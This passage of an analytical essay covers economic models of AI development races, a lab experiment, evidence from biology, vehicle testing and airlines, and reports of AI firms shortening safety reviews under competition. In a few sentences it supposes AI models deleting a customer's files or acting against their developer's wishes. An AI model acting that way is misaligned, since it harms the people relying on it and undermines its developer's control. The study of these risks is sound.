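A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to precautions, so a team gains less by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If two teams know they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety would decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take risks with safety because they expect to be behind. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, and as μ grows, this becomes unlikely faster than a close race does. Private information is therefore more dangerous than public information in the first column and less dangerous in the second.

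By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models might increase risk by showing developers that they are nearly tied. But the model assumes that teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, and this assumption matters a great deal.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Armstrong and his co-authors fix each team's capability in advance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Resources put into safety make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delay its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe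 becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

A much simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose each of n equal firms puts a share z of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its speed spending divided by everyone's, and if it wins, its AI is safe with probability 1 − z. A safe win is worth 1 to it and anything else is worth 0, so its expected payoff is:

(own speed spending ÷ total speed spending) × (1 − z)

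If a firm raises z, the share of its resources it puts into speed, by 1%, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent and its chance of a safe result falls by z/(1 − z) percent. These effects balance when z = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Two firms each put a third of their resources into speed, while five firms each put in four ninths, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 33% to 44%. Speed is worth more to each of five firms because each expects only a fifth of the prize and can gain the other four fifths, whereas each of two firms already expects half.

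Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, but a rival's win is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, this could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

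*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. In the example, the expected harm from catastrophe is 80 whether the firm wins or loses, so it cancels out of the comparison. If a catastrophe did 2,000 in harm instead of 200, winning would still be 60 better than losing. But the harm cancels out only if the firm's own choice does not change the chance of catastrophe. If slowing down made a catastrophe less likely, its size would matter.

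In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms begin to race at an expected loss once the number of firms in the market passes a cutoff. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the same cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the cutoff, they make a catastrophe more likely.

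When a leader's success attracts investment to the whole industry, the extra money could make AI safer if it goes to two or three established developers, but more dangerous if it also pays for many new ones. On this account, a leader could also make the race safer by taking so much business that weaker rivals merge or give up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project.

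One of the three, Polborn (2025), had earlier found the opposite effect, that extra players make everyone less reckless. In that model, all players end up choosing the same level of risky activity, and the danger comes from having at least two competitors. More competitors therefore don't always mean more risk. The result depends on what they compete with, which in the 2026 model is a fixed pool of resources that shifts from safety to speed.

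### A lead as a prize worth rushing for

The models so far assume that a developer already has a lead when it chooses its precautions, but developers can also compete to get one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two equal developers that each choose when to release a new technology. A developer can release early without testing, or test first and decide in the next period. If the technology is safe, the whole market is worth 1 per period. If it is unsafe, serving the whole market costs L in liability, and the developer withdraws it. If both developers release early, they split the market and its liabilities equally. If only one releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after the other enters.

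Suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, L is 1, and tests find every problem. An untested release then loses 0.1 on average (0.45 − 0.55). The developers would jointly earn more by testing first, since an early release teaches them nothing that a test would not. But suppose an early mover keeps 80% of the market, and the technologies are similar enough that there is a 40% chance that both are safe. Counting both periods equally, a developer can expect these payoffs:

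| | Rival tests first | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests first | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Developer releases early | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Releasing early is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore release untested technology and earn 0.20 each, when they could have earned 0.25 each by waiting. The general condition compares the loss from an untested release with the benefit of getting in first:

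benefit of getting in first = weight on second period × chance that both are safe × (k − 1/2)

Here the benefit is 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, more than the expected loss of 0.1. If the early mover kept only 70% of the market, the benefit would be 0.08. Each developer would then wait if it expected the other to wait, but release early if it expected the other to release early. In the second case, the two would share the market and each would lose only 0.05. Choi and his co-authors attribute early release by both developers in this case to the fear of missing out. If the early mover kept only 60%, the benefit would be 0.04 and both would wait.

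A rush is also more likely when the developers' technologies are more similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too. Each developer can then expect a competitor in the second period, which makes an early start more valuable. If the two risks in the example were independent, the chance that both technologies were safe would fall from 40% to about 20%, and early release would no longer be the better choice against every move the rival could make.

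The size of k is therefore crucial, and it probably differs a lot between customers. An early release can bring in user data, and a developer can use a better model to build the next one faster. k is also larger when customers would find it hard to switch, and smaller when they already use several suppliers.

Similar technologies can also have the opposite effect, because a developer can learn from its rival's release. Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, tests find the problem only three quarters of the time, and a developer that releases before its rival keeps 60% of the market. If both release early, each has an expected payoff of 0.10, and if both test first, about 0.07. If only one releases early, its expected payoff is 0.04 and its rival's is 0.16, because the rival learns from the release whether its own technology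 is safe. Each developer does better by testing first, whatever the other does, so both test first.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because both developers would earn more if both released early. But when an unsafe release would do great harm to the public, society is usually better off if both wait. A leader that releases early may help its rivals avoid its mistakes, but it puts its customers and the public at risk.

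### Why three racing developers go so fast

In that model, the damage from an unsafe release ends when the developer withdraws its product. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business, whichever of them caused it. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

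Safety research adds knowledge every month. A developer that moves more slowly therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it, although it also spends longer at each dangerous level. Gan compares several versions of the race:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
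| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the research share at 50%. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the commercial prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race. Gan then adjusted how much an early arrival improves a developer's chance of the prize until three racing developers would choose a research share of exactly 50%. The other rows follow from these choices and show how much would change under different incentives if the starting scenario were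 right.

A developer in the model keeps delaying until another month would reduce the risk too little to be worth it. Gan measures this risk as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole race. If the total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces H by at least:

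N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the result is only r, or 0.25%. The racing developers therefore refuse delays that would be well worth it for all three together.

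The first term is three times r because of what Gan calls the hazard externality. A developer that speeds up adds to a risk that could destroy all three businesses, but it considers only the possible loss of its own. The second term comes from the competition for the prize. A one-year head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The rivals' combined chance falls by the same amount, so the three developers lose nothing in this competition under a rule that slows them all equally.

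How much of the danger comes from each cause depends on the order in which the causes are removed and on the model's inputs. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If the contest is removed second, after the hazard externality, it accounts for only 39%. When the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the average of the two figures for the contest falls from 65% to 44%. When the starting chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make developers choose the 50% research share. The results also depend heavily on safety research making progress. If developers learned nothing from it, delay would only lengthen their exposure to danger, and they would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

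Extra safety spending alone would leave a high chance of catastrophe. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racers would respond by raising their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Adding the common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

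### When one developer slows down

One developer's restraint also achieves little in Gan's calculations. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The careful developer removes most of the danger from its own models, but its rivals still want the prize, and their models can still destroy everyone's business.

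Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and invest more in safety, the rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's formula, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main calculation, the prize is worth exactly three times the rest of the business, so rivals respond only to large cuts.

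If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would weigh the full added danger against the full benefit of an earlier arrival. In practice, developers keep some findings private and publish others late, which leaves them a head start. Foreign rivals outside any agreement can also read what they publish.

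This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, whose formula gives a safety level of zero when two teams are tied. But their teams can still get ahead by dropping precautions, whereas under full sharing in Gan's model, no developer can get ahead at all, and safety spending is fixed. If developers shared their findings about capability but could still gain a few weeks by testing less before a release, sharing might make the race more dangerous.

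### Leaders that can stop and wait

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace for the whole race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point the danger grows with the gap. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

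Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research, because each would gain by racing. Above the upper cutoff, mutual restraint is stable and permanent racing by both firms no longer is. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

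Fudenberg and Koh give an example with these values and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and both then race, so it prefers to race at once. By the same formulas, its payoff would be about 0.370 if the rival joined it in slowing down once they were level. The leader therefore gains from slowing down only if it expects the rival to slow down too.

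A leader can be better placed than its rival to pause first, because it can let the rival catch up without falling behind. But pausing is less attractive when safety research is further behind, because the leader must wait longer and remains exposed to danger in the meantime. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. A big technical success can therefore make a leader less willing to pause, if it makes the leader's models far more capable than anyone knows how to control.

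Information also has a different effect when firms can respond to each other. If firms can hide new models for a time before release, one can break an agreement and build a lead before the other notices. When the danger is between the two cutoffs, too long a delay can make mutual restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by tracking the models that developers use internally. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model act only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety, but the team cannot use that knowledge to reward restraint or respond to a broken promise.

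*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, studies a harsher choice, in which a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from another step is smaller than the added risk of disaster. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. A firm that thinks its rival would never stop has little reason to stop first. When each firm has only moderate trust that the other would stop, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each becomes more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

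### Does a leader's success make the outcome safer?

Suppose one developer's lead grows from three months to a year. The models have different implications for what happens next:

| Model | Effect of a larger lead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner is safer | The runner-up must take more risk to overtake |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safer if weaker firms leave, more dangerous if new ones enter | More firms put a larger share of resources into speed |
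| Choi and colleagues | More premature releases if developers expect such leads to last | A lasting lead is a bigger prize |
| Gan | Slightly less pressure to race | The winner is more certain, but everyone's models remain dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader may pause, unless safety research is far behind | The leader can watch its rival and respond |

Gan's calculations start with developers that are level, but the formula can also be applied to a lead. When one developer is a year ahead of two others, its chance of winning is 55%. An extra month is then worth about 16% less to the leader, and about 6% less to each of the others, than if all three were level. A year's lead would therefore reduce the pressure to race somewhat, but much less than removing the reward for arriving first.

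The first and third answers can both be right, at different times. Once a developer is far ahead, it has more time for precautions. But if developers know that such a lead would last, they have more reason to rush before anyone gains it. The most dangerous period may be just before one developer gains a large lead. If leads disappeared within months, developers would have less reason to rush, but the leader would also have less time for caution. AI developers currently seem closer to this second situation.

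Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, so only the winner's precautions matter. If followers can later build equally dangerous models, as Zhipu reportedly came close to doing after Anthropic held Mythos back, a careful leader only delays the danger. Gan's assumption that every developer adds to the danger then seems more realistic. How much the leader's caution helps depends on what others do with the delay, for example whether software companies fix security flaws before a follower's model can exploit them.

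## Experiments and evidence from other industries

Race models assume that developers weigh the danger of moving fast against the chance of winning, and that they respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested both assumptions by having people play companies in a race. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict how they played. The data did not support either hypothesis. The more interesting results, about how players respond to each other, come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards, so they are weaker evidence.

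### How the race game worked

People recruited online played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

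A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of the player's moves that were Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had made a third of their moves Unsafe therefore had a 20% chance of a setback, while losers faced no risk.

These rules give a player's expected earnings, in points, for a nine-round race:

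| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, a pair earns far more by staying Safe than by both playing Unsafe throughout. But one Unsafe move is enough to beat a Safe rival, and even in the 90% group it brings only a 10% chance of a setback. Close races are dangerous for the same reason in Armstrong et al.'s model. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% may have made no difference because a single Unsafe move earns almost as much in both groups.

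### What the players responded to

The main analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing their first results, the figure was 64%. That gap is just large enough to be statistically significant, so players did not ignore the risk entirely, but many accepted a lot of it. A player in the 90% group who won after choosing Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

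The rival's previous move was a better predictor. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as after a Safe move (logistic regression coefficient 0.607; e^0.607 ≈ 1.8). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Players were likewise more likely to choose Safe after a rival's Safe move. If developers behave like these players, both caution and recklessness could spread from one company to another.

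However, the size of this effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to play Unsafe than others. The coefficient fell to 0.282 (odds about 1.3 times higher) and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence is weaker still for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for each player's first move, the estimate was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that combines all these situations, players who were ahead also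 took slightly more risk than those behind, but the difference was not significant.

One difficulty is that players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who like taking risks in this game whatever their position. Adjusting for the first move removes only some of this bias. A cleaner experiment would be to give randomly chosen players a head start and test whether their rivals became less careful.

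The game also can't show whether, or how much, competition made players less safe, because every player had a rival and nobody developed the same technology alone for comparison. The stakes were only a few pounds, and players could see each other's last move and accumulated risk, while AI developers have to guess how much testing a rival has done. Above all, a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model could also harm rivals and the public.

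### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, compete to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this competition affects the quality of the biologists' work. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive that records when a team collected its data and when it submitted its finished structure. The archive also scores every structure on the same technical measures, such as how detailed the experimental data are and how well the structure fits data set aside for checking.

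Competition was harder to measure because scientists may rush to beat a rival who does not exist. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if the second submitted a structure for the same or a nearly identical protein before the first team's became public. They also predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. A structure with more expected citations is a bigger prize and should attract more rivals.

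They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th, using a sample of 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories. The more promising structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race, although only about 10% of them were in one. Teams finished these structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

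Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, and the quality of their work fell much less than at other laboratories. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens work on promising proteins by about four months and lowers its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a cautious estimate because the publicly funded groups probably compete a little too.

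Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were not measurably worse, which seems to conflict with this explanation. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists expect, because a team that rushes for fear of a rival who never appears counts as having no competition. They therefore compared human proteins, which have more medical uses and attract more races, with those of other organisms. By this method, a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race made teams about two months faster and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is convincing only if human proteins do not have lower quality scores for some other reason. Complexity does not seem to be such a reason, since human proteins are slightly less complex than others, which should improve their scores.

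A survey experiment supports the idea that expecting a rival is enough to make researchers hurry. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random half that another team was very probably working on the same thing. That half expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments. Researchers in most of the other sciences surveyed gave similar answers. Only about a tenth of the biologists contacted replied, and researchers may skip more checks than they admit in a survey.

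Scientists seem to rush to be first even when coming second still has considerable value. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten by a rival were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though the winners did receive more attention.

When scientists later returned to the same proteins, their improved structures closed about 75% of the gap in quality between the rushed originals and what unhurried teams would probably have produced. But improving a structure usually means doing a new experiment. If one scientist spends six months on a rough structure and another then spends a year on a good one, they have used 18 months for a result that the first could have reached in 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

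### When customers want a lenient test

Other scientists want accurate structures, so they have a reason to correct poor ones. But in vehicle emissions testing, the customer often wants an inaccurate result, because a driver with a polluting car wants it to pass and most of the harm from its exhaust falls on other people.

New York State leaves vehicle emissions testing to private garages and fixes the price, so garages cannot attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, so the increase meant passing roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor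 had about three times that effect.

The increase is small, but it appears where garages would profit from cheating. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force, did not become more lenient when they had more competitors nearby. Competition also made little difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to fake, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New facilities, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Garages lost business when they failed a car, since its owner was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

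The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test vehicles in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study 13 local markets that gained a competitor. It compares the same car at the same station before and after the competitor opened. The chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many cars for polluting. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for being easy.

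Barahona and colleagues attribute the difference between Chile and New York to the number of firms already in each market. The effect in Chile was strongest when a monopoly gained its first competitor. Where several firms already compete, many of them are lenient, so one more firm changes little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile's capital, where many firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

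Air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a competitor. That is surprisingly large for a five-point rise in emissions passes, and because there were so few markets, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Road accidents did not increase, although stations had become just as lenient about brakes and steering. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice mechanical problems even when a car passes, then repair the car or drive more carefully. Drivers have good reason to, since they could be hurt in a crash.

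Manufacturers can be similarly lenient with themselves. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined actual emissions with data on standards, prices and the number of similar cars available to buyers. The research linked fiercer competition to more cheating. This finding depends more on mathematical models than the Chilean result does, because no outside decision changed how many competitors a carmaker had.

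### When competition does not reduce safety

Plane crashes harm an airline's own customers and are hard to hide. When the United States let airlines set their own fares and enter new routes in the late 1970s, many people, including the economist Shughart, expected competition to make flying more dangerous. His study of deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986 did not support that prediction. Deaths had been falling since the early years of commercial flight, so he tested whether deregulation changed the trend, but fatal crashes are so rare that a modest change would be hard to detect. Airlines also remained under federal safety rules, so the result does not show that competition would be harmless without them.

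Financial pressure may still matter. Peter Madsen, a management researcher, studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was near its financial target, and became less likely as it moved further above or below. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by spending slightly less on maintenance, while one far below cannot. The pattern appeared in both 915 accidents and 5,829 less serious incidents, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen measured each airline against its own target, so his study offers little evidence about the effect of a successful rival.

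Competition can also improve quality when customers see and value it. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they faced more competition. Shoppers notice empty shelves and can go elsewhere. In health care, though, patients can benefit from a hospital's dishonesty. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study in which competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were, putting some in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because rival centres did the same, the overall effect on patients' health was negligible.

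### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Buyers can judge some kinds of AI safety for themselves. A bank will notice if a model deletes its files or reveals customers' data, and will bear much of the cost. For failures like these, AI resembles air travel, and competition could push developers to be more careful. But the bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. Other people would suffer most of that harm, as they do with exhaust fumes, and the bank could not easily check how thorough the tests were. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce investment in this second kind of safety.

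Some customers may even prefer a less careful developer, because safeguards against dangerous requests can also block harmless ones. A frustrated customer can try another model, much as a driver can try another garage. Unlike the garages, though, AI developers can also compete on price and on what their models can do, so they have more ways to win customers without relaxing their safeguards. However, a price war would leave less money for safety.

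The inspection stations may resemble the outside organisations that test AI models more than they resemble the developers. If developers can choose who tests their models, a tester that finds fewer problems may get more work. In Chile, leniency spread as soon as a second firm arrived, even though government agents made unannounced visits and could recommend penalties. Approving several testers could therefore make the tests less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chooses which one to use.

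The Chilean results suggest that a leading AI developer would relieve little of the competitive pressure by taking market share from rivals while two or three strong competitors remain. Structural biologists hurried when they merely expected a rival, and AI developers know they have rivals. If Madsen's pattern applies to AI, the temptation to cut corners may be greatest at a company that can barely meet its financial target by releasing a product on time, which could as easily be the leader as a follower.

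Developers can repair some mistakes more easily than biologists can. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model without starting again. But it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. And if someone uses a rushed model in a serious attack, correcting the model later does not undo the harm.

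## Whether AI developers have cut safety work when a rival pulled ahead

Models of competitive races and evidence from older industries suggest that a strong rival can make a company less careful. Showing that this has happened at an AI developer requires a rival's advance, a later cut in testing time, safety staff, computing power or written rules, and a document or witness that connects the two. The evidence should also give some reason to think the developer would not have made the cut anyway. AI companies release models and rewrite policies every few months, so some change will follow almost any rival's launch by coincidence.

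### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but had been slow to release them. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in AI products. The plan included a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March. Bloomberg then reported that the manager in charge of AI governance had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their assessment and added further risks to it.

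This is fairly strong evidence because the trigger is clear, the review process became faster, and an internal document links the two. But the reviewers were mostly worried about false or offensive answers, so the case is weaker evidence of how Google would treat a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dissolved its ethics and society team, which advised product designers, during a round of layoffs. But the team had already shrunk from about 30 people to about seven in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. An executive told the team at the time that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. That pressure probably played a part, but ChatGPT's success can't have caused the larger cut. Microsoft also kept a separate office for responsible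 AI, and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, some testers had only days to test new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

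People who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. OpenAI gives another reason in its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It says new training methods had let the company improve models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the policy covers now goes through automated tests. If a model's scores stay below set levels, a group of OpenAI's leaders can decide it needs no further examination. If the scores are worrying, or the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to make the model misbehave.

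Computers can run tests overnight that would take people weeks, so a shorter testing period isn't necessarily worse. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. If GPT-4's testers really needed two months to find some of its abilities, a few days could be too short for a more capable model, however many tests OpenAI runs at once.

The effects of competition are also hard to separate from those of faster research. A developer that can improve its model every two months has a reason to release that often even without a rival, since customers will pay for the better version. A rival gives it more reason not to wait. The reports show that tests became shorter and that some people involved felt competitive pressure, but they don't show how long OpenAI would have tested its models without competitors.

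### Permission to match a careless rival

The same policy lets OpenAI lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. The policy defines these levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must ordinarily have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. To lower its requirements, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

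The rule appeared three months after DeepSeek released R1, but OpenAI names no rival in the policy and refers only to a growing number of companies with frontier models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the rule as a way of responding to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The rule is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thinks it might do than of a response to any particular competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI explained that decision by saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, so the decision has no documented link to rivals.

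OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but that may still allow a large cut. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's score 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. If every other developer had the same rule, they could all do this, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone.

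The condition about overall risk might prevent that, though how strict it is depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who can already use the rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one, so lowering OpenAI's safeguards might add little risk of this kind. But if the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, each poorly controlled model adds a danger of its own. If two such models each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of disaster would be 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A rival's carelessness would not justify lowering safeguards in that case, because a second careless developer would nearly double the risk.

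Google's caution, like OpenAI's, may depend on what other developers do. In 2025, Google warned that it might not adopt some of its safety measures unless others adopted similar ones, arguing that some measures do society much less good if only one company takes them.

### OpenAI's "code red"

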